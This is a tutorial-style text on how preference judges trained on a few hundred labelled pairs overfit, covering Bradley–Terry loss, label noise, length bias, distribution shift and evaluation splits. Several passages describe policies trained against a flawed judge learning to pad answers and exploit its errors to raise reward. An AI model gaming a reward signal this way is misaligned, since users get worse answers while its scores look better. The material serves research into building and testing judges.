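# Overfitting and generalisation in preference judges trained on small labelled sets

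## What a preference judge is and how it can fail on new answers

A preference judge is a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers to the same prompt people would prefer. Developers of language models rely on such judges because most of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness, cannot be defined by a formula. But a person comparing two answers can usually pick the more helpful one, and a judge trained on enough of these choices can cheaply make millions more.

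A preference judge is trained on people's comparisons between answers that particular models wrote to particular prompts, and is then used on other prompts and other models' answers. This change hardly matters if the judge has learnt what people value. But it may have learnt a feature that merely accompanied what people valued in the training answers, such as length or a bulleted layout. It can then misjudge new answers where the feature appears without the qualities people value, or the qualities without the feature. This can easily happen when the judge is trained on only a few hundred comparisons.

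### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference judge is trained on *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer is better. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, imagines a medical prompt with two answers, one cautious and open about its uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater picks the cautious answer. The label records only that choice, not how much the rater cared about caution or would have minded a longer answer.

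Preference labels come from several sources. For InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors through a screening test and asked them to rank model outputs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces still produce the data behind the most popular models. Users also supply comparisons when a chat product shows them two replies and asks which they prefer. Some labels need no rater. For a maths problem, a correct solution can be labelled preferred and an incorrect one rejected. A preference supplied by another model instead of a person is called a *pseudo-label*.

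Sometimes a preference label is assigned without anyone directly comparing the two answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) starts with pairs of Reddit stories written to the same prompt and treats the story with more votes as the preferred one. The voters may not have read both stories.

Any preference label is relative. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, so the preferred one may only be less bad. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, from "much better" to "slightly better", but developers usually reduce this to a binary choice for training. Labels are also less authoritative than the answers in a mathematics dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes them as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree, and notes that a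 labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A judge that agreed with every label in a dataset would therefore have copied the labellers' mistakes too.

Judges have three main uses. They rank models by comparing two systems' answers to the same prompts and counting wins. They also choose among samples, where one model writes, for example, sixteen answers and the user sees only the one the judge ranks highest. In training, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge prefers. A model whose answers are judged is a *generator*, and a generator being trained against the judge is a *policy*.

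The judge's errors affect these jobs differently. When the judge ranks models, errors that favour each model equally tend to cancel out. They don't when it picks the best of sixteen answers, because the answer it picks is more likely than the others to be one it overrates. Training repeats that selection thousands of times and changes the generator after each round.

### Scalar reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

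A *scalar reward model* gives each answer a numerical score, r, and the answer with the higher score wins. It is usually built by adding a single layer to an existing language model. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long vector of internal activations, and the added layer computes r as a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

Raters supply choices, though, never scores, so training needs a link between the two. The standard link is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in their scores, d = r(A) − r(B), through the logistic function:

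P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near-certainty. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that people prefer A is about 0.69.

The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the answer people chose. If they chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If they chose B, which the judge gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Each pair pushes on the score difference in proportion to the probability the judge gives to the answer people rejected, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

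This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and Zhao proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the training data give no reason to think that an answer scoring 1.2 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 0.9 on another.

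The loss also never reaches zero. Suppose a judge scores the preferred answer, A, at 1.2 and the other, B, at 0.4. Doubling both scores lowers the loss on the pair from 0.37 to 0.18 without changing the ranking. On a small training set, a judge can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident about pairs it already ranks correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.8 is right when about 69 in 100 raters would choose A, but a dataset with one label per pair records only one rater's choice, which is too little to show whether the confidence is justified.

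The model also simplifies by assuming that one number can sum up an answer. Zhao notes that real preferences involve fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values. The model is still useful because it gives a simple loss.

One variant needs no added layer. It trains a language model directly on preference pairs, then divides the probability the trained model gives an answer by the probability the starting model gave it. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, times a constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an implicit reward model, and the version with the added layer an explicit one. Both can learn from the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the score, but this affects how they behave on unfamiliar answers.

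### Generative judges

A *generative judge* reads the prompt and both answers and writes its verdict as text, "A" or "B". Raychev and colleagues separate an answer-only form, which outputs the verdict at once, from a thinking form, which first writes out a chain of reasoning and then gives a verdict that depends on it. Much as in the mathematics above, the answer-only form assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and training can lower the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. But a generative judge doesn't derive its verdict from a separate score for each answer, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which a scalar reward model cannot do.

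A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers does not affect the scores. A generative judge that reads both answers at once may favour whichever comes first. Evaluators therefore often report *consistent accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders.

*CAMEL (2026)* describes a trade-off between scalar reward models and generative judges. Scalar reward models are efficient and stable, but they output only a number, which explains little. A generative judge can show its reasoning, but each token it writes takes more computation. Some language-model judges check a single answer against a criterion, such as whether it contains a hallucination. These are called pointwise judges, while those that compare two answers are called pairwise judges.

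### Overfitting and distribution shift

The following chapters use an invented but realistic example. A team has 500 labelled pairs of answers, with four pairs for each of 125 prompts, and a single generator wrote all the answers. The team trains its judge on the 300 pairs from 75 of the prompts. The other 200 pairs, from the remaining 50 prompts, form the *held-out set*, which the team doesn't use for training or for any tuning decision. Accuracy on any set is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the preferred answer higher, with a tie counting as half.

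Suppose the judge gets 96% of the 300 training pairs right and 72% of the 200 held-out pairs. The prompts in both sets come from the same source and the same generator answered them, so the held-out pairs are not a new kind of data. The lower score is due to *overfitting*, which means the judge has fitted peculiarities of the training pairs that do not carry over to the held-out pairs.

Now the team replaces its generator with a newer model, collects human labels on 200 of the new model's pairs, and finds that the judge is right on 63% of them, a further drop of nine points. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the prompts or answers in a judge's training data and those it is later used on. It can lower a judge's accuracy even if the judge scored as well on its held-out set as on its training pairs.

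*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the judge's input as a combination of a prompt distribution (the paper's term is "question distribution") and a response distribution. The prompt distribution covers subject matter and difficulty. The response distribution covers the kinds of answers a given generator produces and how often it produces each, including its style, the mistakes typical of its level of ability, and the quirks of its model family. In symbols, a prompt x appears with probability p(x), and the generator then writes each of the two answers with probability g(y | x). Either p or g can change while the other stays the same, so separating them helps to identify what has shifted.

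Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, name the two cases prompt shift and response shift. Prompt shift arises when a judge that learnt on one domain has to label prompts from another. Response shift arises when a different model answers the same prompts, or when the original model has had further training. For the team with 500 pairs, the possibilities look like this:

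| Pairs | Prompts | Generator | What lower accuracy than on the line above it, or on the held-out set, would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 training pairs | 75 training prompts | original | (starting point) |
| 200 held-out pairs | 50 others from the same source | original | overfitting |
| New pairs | same source | newer model | response shift |
| New pairs | another domain | original | prompt shift |

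The team's own data cover only the first two lines, so the team cannot use its 72% figure to predict how well the judge will do on the newer model's answers.

The split is less clear in practice. A response shift may change an answer's words but not its meaning, as in the paraphrased and translated answers that Razin and colleagues consider. Comparing answers from two generators is also new for a judge trained on pairs from one, because differences in style can now correspond to which generator wrote each answer. A drop in accuracy may come from the pairs rather than the judge. If the newer model's two answers are closer in quality, people will disagree about more pairs, and any judge would score lower. Before attributing the whole nine-point drop to the judge, the team should check how often its raters agree on the new pairs.

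### When the judge's verdicts change the answers

A judge that only ranks finished models faces a different distribution of answers when somebody releases a new model, but a judge used in training changes the distribution through its own verdicts. In the procedure that Raychev and colleagues use, the current policy writes two new answers to a prompt at each step, the judge picks one, and the update makes answers like the winner more probable. The next pair therefore comes from a slightly different policy. After enough steps, the judge is comparing answers unlike any that its raters saw, and the policy has come to produce them by following the judge's preferences, including its errors.

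*Overoptimisation* is training a policy against a judge until real quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising. It differs from overfitting, in which the judge itself fits its training labels too closely. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) expect judges trained on little preference data to be more susceptible to overoptimisation. The common precaution is to limit how far the policy can drift from its starting model. Because the judge's score rises throughout, detecting the problem requires a *reference evaluator*, which is a separate judge, person or automatic checker that was not used in the training.

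The team with 300 training pairs can give its judge more to learn from in two broad ways. One is *pair augmentation*, which recombines, samples or writes answers to make training pairs beyond those that people labelled. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) have a model write a second answer to the same query for each labelled answer. The second answer should earn the opposite label but match the first in style, length and topic. A *counterfactual pair* is two answers that differ, as far as possible, only in the quality being judged.

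A *refresh* retrains the judge, or trains it further, on pairs made from newer outputs. Ouyang and colleagues describe this cycle for InstructGPT. They collect comparisons of outputs from the current best policy, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new policy. Each cycle needs new labels. A team that could afford only 500 labels at the start will be tempted to use pseudo-labels instead, but pseudo-labels from the old judge will repeat its errors on the same answers that made the refresh necessary.

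## Why a small set of labels leaves the judge underdetermined

The team's judge does much worse on its held-out pairs (72%) than on its training pairs (96%) because 300 labels rule out very few judges. Each label is a choice between two answers, so the set carries at most 300 bits of information, while a judge built on a current language model can have billions of adjustable weights. The labels therefore leave the judge *underdetermined*, meaning that many settings of its weights reproduce the labels equally well but give different verdicts on new answers.

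*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary scalar reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. It trains the model further, without new human labels, to lower the scores of whichever summaries it currently ranks top among several samples while still fitting the original preference pairs. When the retrained model picked the best of several summaries, its picks beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, against 32.0% for the original model's picks. The original pairs were compatible with both models, and ordinary training happened to produce the worse one.

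### Memorised answers

The crudest way to fit a label is to memorise the pair. A scalar reward model can do this only through something in the answers, such as a name or an opening phrase that occurs in one preferred answer and hardly anywhere else. Recognising the prompt doesn't help, because only the difference between the two answers' scores matters.

Even the single layer added to make a scalar reward model can usually fit any set of labels on 300 pairs. Each pair gives a vector, the difference between the two answers' activations. If the 300 vectors are linearly independent, which is likely when each has several thousand entries, the layer's weights can be chosen to produce any 300 score differences. The layer could fit either the real labels or 300 labels decided by coin toss, so high training accuracy is almost no evidence that the judge has learnt what people value.

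Having four pairs per prompt makes memorising even easier. If the pairs come from a ranking of a few answers, the same answer appears in several of them, and the judge can fit all of those pairs by memorising one phrase. The 300 pairs then contain fewer than 300 independent observations of what people prefer.

In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) generated 100 random paths through a maze, showed a person videos of two agents at a time, and trained a neural network on the person's choices. With 100 choices, the network predicted 79.8% of test preferences correctly. But a map of its scores showed high reward for moving down near the starting point and little sensible structure elsewhere, and an agent trained on those scores simply moved down. With 200 choices, test accuracy rose to 89.6%. A judge can therefore do fairly well on test pairs and still be useless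 as a reward, though the counts from one maze don't carry over to language models.

### Features that accompany quality

A language-model judge can usually fit many labels at once by using a feature that correlates with quality in the sample. Length is the best-documented example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the published evidence that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers, and that training against a reward model greatly amplifies even a slight skew toward length.

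The link between answer length and human preference varies a lot in strength between datasets. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a classifier to predict the human label from answer length alone. Its accuracy ranged from 0.49 on a set of assistant dialogues, which is no better than guessing, to 0.96 on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The direction of the link also varies. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, found that the preferred answers tend to be wordier in the public dataset Nectar but less wordy in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that learned to favour longer answers from Nectar would also favour them on PPE Best-of-K, where doing so would make it less accurate.

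In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out two ways such a feature gains weight in a simplified linear form of direct preference optimisation, the method behind the implicit reward models described earlier. Either preferred answers are longer on average, so length predicts the winner directly, or differences in length correlate with differences in quality, so some of the weight that belongs to quality goes to length. They also split the error on new data into a part that shrinks as training pairs are added and a part that does not, because it comes from the make-up of those pairs.

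Even with unlimited data, a judge can give weight to a useless feature because it has only an imperfect measure of quality. In a toy regression from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preference depends only on an answer's content, and a common cause drives both content and length. The regression receives length and an estimate of content, and gives length a weight of about 0.53, though its true effect is zero. This happens because length carries information about content that the estimate misses. More data of the same kind would only make the 0.53 more precise. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Tie Learning* that equally good answers of different lengths would supply the missing information.

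### Two features and 300 pairs

A small sample adds its own error, even if the judge measures quality perfectly. Suppose the judge scores an answer as w_q times its quality plus w_l times its length, and people care only about quality, so the right weights are 1 and 0. For each pair, let q and l be the differences between the two answers in quality and length, scaled so that each has a variance of 1. Across the 300 training pairs, q and l correlate at 0.9. The longer answer is worse in only about 14% of pairs, usually by a small amount.

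It helps to rewrite the score difference in terms of how far the two features rise together and how far they part:

d = a × (q + l)/√2 + b × (q − l)/√2

where a = (w_q + w_l)/√2 and b = (w_q − w_l)/√2. The combination (q + l)/√2 has a variance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The combination (q − l)/√2 has a variance of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the training pairs hardly ever separate the two features.

Training a scalar judge is logistic regression on score differences, as Zhao notes, so the usual standard errors apply. A pair's information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people prefer the first answer. It reaches 0.25 when the choice is a toss-up and averages about 0.2 here. The standard error of each weight is one over the square root of the number of pairs, times the information per pair, times the variance:

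standard error of a = 1/√(300 × 0.2 × 1.9) ≈ 0.09

standard error of b = 1/√(300 × 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.41

The labels therefore determine the sum of the two weights more than four times as precisely as the difference between them. The team would need 5,700 pairs from the same source, 19 times as many, to reduce the error in b to 0.09.

The right value of b is about 0.71, so an error of 0.41 is large. The table shows the effect of underestimating b, which shifts weight from quality to length. A pair counts as correct when the judge favours the better answer, and q and l are assumed to be normally distributed. The last column reverses the correlation to −0.9, as with a generator whose longer answers are mostly worse.

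| Error in b | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Correct when q and l correlate at 0.9 | Correct when they correlate at −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| One standard error | 0.71 | 0.29 | 96% | 91% |
| Two standard errors | 0.42 | 0.58 | 92% | 38% |

The judge has about a one in six chance of erring by at least one standard error in this direction, and about a one in forty-four chance of erring by two or more. It is just as likely to err the other way and penalise length. The judge in the bottom row gives more weight to length than to quality. It still gets 92% of ordinary pairs right, because the longer answer in those pairs is nearly always the better one.

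The error in b is hard to detect on held-out pairs from the same source. On these pairs (q − l)/√2 is typically about 0.32, so an error of 0.41 in b shifts the score difference by only 0.13. The much smaller error in a shifts it by the same amount, because it multiplies a combination that is typically about 1.4. Noise in the human labels makes the error in b even harder to detect. Measured against labels with the noise this model implies, the judge in the bottom row loses less than one percentage point of held-out accuracy, while chance alone moves a score on 200 pairs by about three points.

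When one answer in a pair is one standard deviation longer and one standard deviation poorer than the other, people would choose the shorter, better answer 73% of the time. The judge in the bottom row gives that answer a probability of 46%, so it picks the wrong one. Pairs like this would turn up less than once in 100,000 pairs from the original source, so neither the training pairs nor the held-out pairs would contain one. A new generator that pads its weak answers produces them all the time, and a policy trained against this judge may do the same, because padding raises its reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention seeing policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

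This calculation understates how underdetermined the judge is. Real answers differ in thousands of ways, and the pairs constrain some combinations of features even less than they constrain b. The formula also treats the 300 pairs as independent, but four pairs on one prompt may not be. On the other hand, a pair written so that quality and length diverge constrains b far more than an ordinary pair does. A later chapter covers such pairs.

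### Noisy and ambiguous labels

Some of the 300 labels will be wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites agreement rates from the early large preference datasets: about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among the labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT. If two raters each err independently with probability e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so 72.6% agreement implies that each rater errs about 16% of the time. In practice, some of the disagreement is a difference of taste.

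At that rate, about 49 of the team's 300 training labels are wrong. The judge disagrees with only 12 of its training labels, so it must have fitted at least 37 of the wrong ones.

A judge trained on a large dataset can score a pair correctly even when its label is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic dialogues in different orders and averaged the score differences. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favoured the answer that the human labeller had rejected, even though every model had trained on that label. In one such pair, a user asks how to study for a test. The answer labelled as preferred says only that this is a tough one, while the rejected answer gives a paragraph of sensible advice.

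To check the vote, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the ten reward models' vote most strongly supported that label, on 54.4% where the vote was evenly balanced, and on 16.4% of the 500 where it most strongly contradicted the label. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so this does not prove that the human labels were wrong. Judges trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest votes also did badly on the validation set, and those trained on the next 20% learned almost nothing, with accuracy of about 50%.

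Other results from the same year suggest that label noise does little harm. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets of at least 30,000 pairs each. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predictions became less confident, with probabilities closer to 0.5, but their rankings seldom reversed.

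Label noise is a bigger problem for small datasets than for large ones. If a share e of the labels flips at random, the average signal from each label shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, or to 0.4 when e is 30%, while the random scatter stays about the same. Matching the precision of clean labels then takes roughly 1/0.4², or about six, times as many labels. At that noise level, 100,000 pairs give about the same precision as 16,000 clean ones, which is still plenty, but 300 pairs give only the precision of about 48.

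Aouad and colleagues saw something similar at a larger scale. They replaced clean labels with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. Reward still improved with more comparisons much as before, but less regularly, and they suggest that averaging out the noise takes extra samples. But more samples only average out random errors. If raters consistently overrate confident-sounding answers, more labels from them will train the judge to overrate those answers too.

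### Scores that keep growing

The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so if a judge can rank all 300 pairs correctly, no setting of its weights minimises the loss, and the score differences grow until the team stops the run. Contradictory labels limit this growth. If 100 similar pairs split 69 to 31, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.8, because a larger difference raises the loss on the 31 more than it lowers it on the 69. But a judge flexible enough to tell those 100 pairs apart by their incidental wording no longer has to give them all the same score difference, so the limit disappears.

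Score differences grow more slowly as training proceeds, because the gradient from each pair shrinks with the probability the judge gives the rejected answer. That probability is 12% at a score difference of 2, 0.7% at 5 and 0.005% at 10. Once the easy pairs have reached a difference of 5, any pair that the judge still ranks against its label has a gradient more than 70 times as large as an easy pair's. Many of the pairs still misranked at that stage are mislabelled, so late training consists largely of memorising wrong labels.

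The inflated scores also make the judge's probabilities unreliable. A judge that gives 99% to its choice on every training pair will give similar figures on new pairs, including many that it gets wrong. The flipped labels in the experiments by Shen and colleagues offer indirect evidence. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average gap between the judge's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. Judges trained on the unaltered labels had been overconfident, and the contradictory labels made them less so. Measuring accuracy alone won't reveal this problem, because overconfidence doesn't change which response the judge ranks higher.

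### How accuracy depends on the number of labels

In the best-known measurement, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same pairs gave no improvement over one, while a single pass over four times as many pairs did substantially better. Larger judges did not need many fewer comparisons to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that some of their other internal results contradicted this.

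Work from 2024 and 2025 on much larger sets mostly found modest gains from adding data. Shen and colleagues measured their largest gains, 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the data, on a safety dataset. On a general benchmark outside the training source, more data often failed to help and sometimes hurt, and 10,000 pairs from the safety dataset beat 140,000 from another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter judge to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

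In 2026, Aouad and colleagues revisited Gao and colleagues' design with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured how much better the answers became when the judge picked the best of many samples. The improvement grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling added a little less than the one before. The fitted curve is already climbing at 600 comparisons, where the judges of 2022 were still close to guessing. But the 600 comparisons cover just two prompts, with 300 pairs on each, so they are weak evidence about a team with 300 pairs spread over 75 prompts.

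The measurements closest to the team's situation come from Cao and colleagues. They adapted four judges to 17 public sources of preference pairs, with labels from people, AI models and benchmark criteria, using two methods. The first was fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices inside the model. The second left the model unchanged, had it compare each pair of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, and fitted one weight per attribute to the labels from each source. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent.

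| Judge | No training | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | 87 weights, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 |

With 256 labels per source, fine-tuning made two of the four judges worse and barely changed another. Fitting the 87 weights helped all four, and on three of them it did better with 32 labels than fine-tuning did with 256. With the full training set of about 37,500 pairs, fine-tuning did better than the fixed attributes on three judges. Cao and colleagues' explanation, which fits the mechanisms above, is that a label specifies which answer should win but not which of the judge's perceptions or priorities should change, and a few hundred labels are too few to determine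 that.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found a similar pattern with 3,349 human labels. When they retrained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on these labels, its accuracy on 590 test pairs fell from 0.700 to 0.659. Accuracy fell on safety questions but rose slightly on the rest. A *probe*, a small classifier with 41 parameters that reads the original judge's internal activations, reached 0.753 with the same labels. However, they did not tune the fine-tuning recipe, and in another comparison with equal labels, LoRA scored 0.724 and the probe 0.634. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning with this many labels can do worse than no training, but not that it must fail.

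A team can overfit a judge to a small labelled set by revising its prompt, without training any weights. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers rated 540 texts for faithfulness and repeatedly revised a DeepSeek judge's prompt until its ratings matched theirs better. On 108 fresh texts, DeepSeek's agreement with the human ratings fell from 0.555 to 0.350, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement for another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same materials. The size of DeepSeek's fall is uncertain with only 108 texts, but it was large enough for the researchers to switch judges.

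### When pretraining makes a few hundred labels enough

The 2022 judges that needed 2,000 comparisons started out less accurate than the 2026 judges that gain from 32. Gao and colleagues put a new scoring layer on an early GPT-3-style model, so the judge began at chance and had to learn from the labels which features of an answer matter. A current chat model already judges about two in three pairs of answers correctly. It has learned the features in pretraining, so the labels only have to set their relative importance.

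Two findings suggest how much of the relevant information judges already contain. Cao and colleagues report that when two judges pick different winners, they still agree on 86% of the attribute comparisons, such as which answer is more specific. The judges differ mostly in how much weight they give each attribute. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the more attractive answer is the worse one. The judges picked the right answer only 46% of the time on average, while probes on their activations reached 85%. Part of the probes' accuracy came from learning that shorter answers win on this benchmark, but they still reached 69% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features.

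A few hundred labels can also be enough to correct a judge's outputs. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) used human ratings, not pairs, and found that a simple recalibration of the judge's rating probabilities with 100 labelled items came within 0.011 of its full-data score on all three benchmarks. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses 20 to 320 labels to correct the judge's outputs without fine-tuning it, on the grounds that fine-tuning is difficult with so few labels.

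Pretraining helps less when the judge cannot detect the quality it is meant to assess. The 86% agreement is an average. For judges that chose different winners, agreement was 92% on harmfulness but only 66% on whether the final answer was correct and 64% on factual accuracy. If a judge can't distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one, reweighting the qualities it can detect won't give it that ability, and 300 labels are far too few to teach it mathematics.

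Pretraining also cannot separate features that the labelled pairs never separate. The two-feature judge above started with a perfect measure of quality and had only two weights to learn, yet its standard error was still 0.41. A strong prior towards quality would help, but a pretrained model's prior may already favour length.

Corrections learned from a few hundred labels also transfer poorly to items from other sources. In preliminary tests, *Human-Residual Steering* applied corrections learned on one rating benchmark to another, using seven benchmarks in all. The error was 0.473 when training and test items came from the same benchmark and 0.850 when they came from different ones. The simple recalibration transferred better, with an error of 0.732, but still did much worse than training on the test benchmark itself.

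## Splitting the data and reading held-out accuracy

The team should split its 500 pairs before training, because accuracy on a pair doesn't show how well the judge generalises once it has trained on that pair or a very similar one. Most splitting mistakes let near-copies of training pairs into the held-out set, which raises the score and hides overfitting.

### Deciding what to hold out

The team should split the data by prompt, counting rewordings as the same prompt, so that all four pairs on a prompt land on the same side. If the team instead shuffled the 500 pairs and trained on a random 300, only about 6% of held-out pairs would have all three other pairs on their prompt held out too. For the other 94%, the judge would have trained on the same prompt and, if the pairs came from rankings, often on one of the answers. Memorising would then help on held-out pairs too, and the gap between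 96% and 72% that exposed the overfitting would narrow. Sampling new answers to the training prompts doesn't remove the problem, since nearly all the judges that Singh and colleagues trained did better on new answers to familiar questions than on new questions.

The team should also split the data before augmenting pairs. If somebody paraphrases an answer, or writes a second answer to go with it, the new pair belongs on the same side as the original. This is easy to get wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school maths questions into templates at several difficulty levels and fills them with different names and numbers. Qiu first split the templates separately within each level, so no template appeared on both sides. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and most of the questions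 on the smaller side also appeared on the larger one. Splitting again by original question left the main result unchanged, but a secondary correction did slightly worse than under the first split. Part of that decline may have come from the new split leaving fewer distinct questions to estimate the correction from.

If several generators wrote the answers, the team should choose at least one and keep every pair that includes its answers out of training. In the running example a single model wrote all the answers, so the team can use the newer model's 200 pairs as the held-out set instead. If the judge will supply the reward for training a policy, answers from a later checkpoint of that policy (a copy saved further on in its training) make a better held-out set than answers from an unrelated model. If the prompts are dated, holding out the latest ones imitates real use, because users will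 write their prompts after the judge's training data ends.

### Keeping tuning and benchmarks apart from the final test

A held-out score is trustworthy only if nobody has used it to choose anything. Suppose the team trains ten equally accurate judges and, for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on an eighth of the pairs. On 200 pairs, the top judge's score will exceed its true accuracy by about 2.7 points on average, through luck alone. So the team has to take its tuning data from the 75 training prompts. Fifteen prompts are too few to separate similar settings, but the team can train on 60 prompts and tune on the other 15, repeating this five times with a different 15 each time.

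With more data, a fixed split is simpler. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had a language model write small programs that score answers. They used 500 pairs from each dataset to pick the best programs and set their thresholds, and measured accuracy on up to 5,000 others. The rule also covers informal choices. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers it cheating to adjust a judge's prompt after looking through its disagreements with the human labels and then test it on the same items. The DeepSeek judge in the previous chapter shows how much this can matter.

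Public benchmarks provide ready-made test pairs, but their prompts may already be in the training data. Lambert names web scraping as the most common cause, and users also paste benchmark questions into chat products whose logs later become training prompts. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that some of its 80,000 preference pairs shared prompts with RewardBench. Retraining after removing about 3,000 pairs raised the scores, which showed that the overlap had not been inflating them.

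The usual contamination check looks for runs of about eight words that a training prompt shares with a benchmark prompt. It misses paraphrases, and it can miss a maths problem with its numbers changed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open language models, adds a measure of similarity in meaning and has another language model decide whether the close matches are contamination. With 125 prompts, the team can find and read the nearest benchmark prompts themselves. The team can't check the pretraining data of the judge's base model, which is a reason to trust freshly written prompts more.

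### Four test cells

Prompts and generators can each be familiar or new, which gives four kinds of test.

| | Original generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, new answers | A score well below training accuracy suggests that the judge memorised particular answers | A score below the original generator's on these prompts suggests response shift |
| Held-out prompts | A score below that on training prompts suggests that the judge learnt things specific to those prompts, such as the right answer to each | The closest match to real use; a drop larger than the other two combined suggests that the two changes make each other worse |

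The 96% accuracy on the training pairs doesn't belong in this table because the judge trained on those answers. To fill the top left cell, the team would have to sample new answers to its training prompts and pay for more labels. If it can afford to fill only one more cell, the bottom right is the best choice.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) used an early version of this design, changing the prompts, the answers or both. Singh and colleagues were more careful when comparing generators, keeping only questions that appeared in both the weak and the strong generators' sets so that they wouldn't mistake an effect of the questions for an effect of the answers. The team can do the same by having the newer model answer the 50 held-out prompts.

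Their design still has one selection effect. Each pair needed one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator, so questions that a generator always got right or always got wrong were dropped. This removed the hardest questions for weak generators and the easiest for strong ones, leaving mostly questions of medium difficulty. A team that discards pairs its raters call ties is making a similar selection, and should expect a lower score in real use if ties are common there.

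### Plain and consistent accuracy

Consistent accuracy counts only the pairs on which the judge is right in both orders. Plain accuracy, averaged over the two orders, gives half credit for a pair on which the order decides the verdict, since the judge is then right once and wrong once:

plain accuracy = consistent accuracy + ½ × (share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order)

The two measures have different chance levels, and the level for consistent accuracy depends on how the judge goes about being uninformative.

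| Judge | Plain accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
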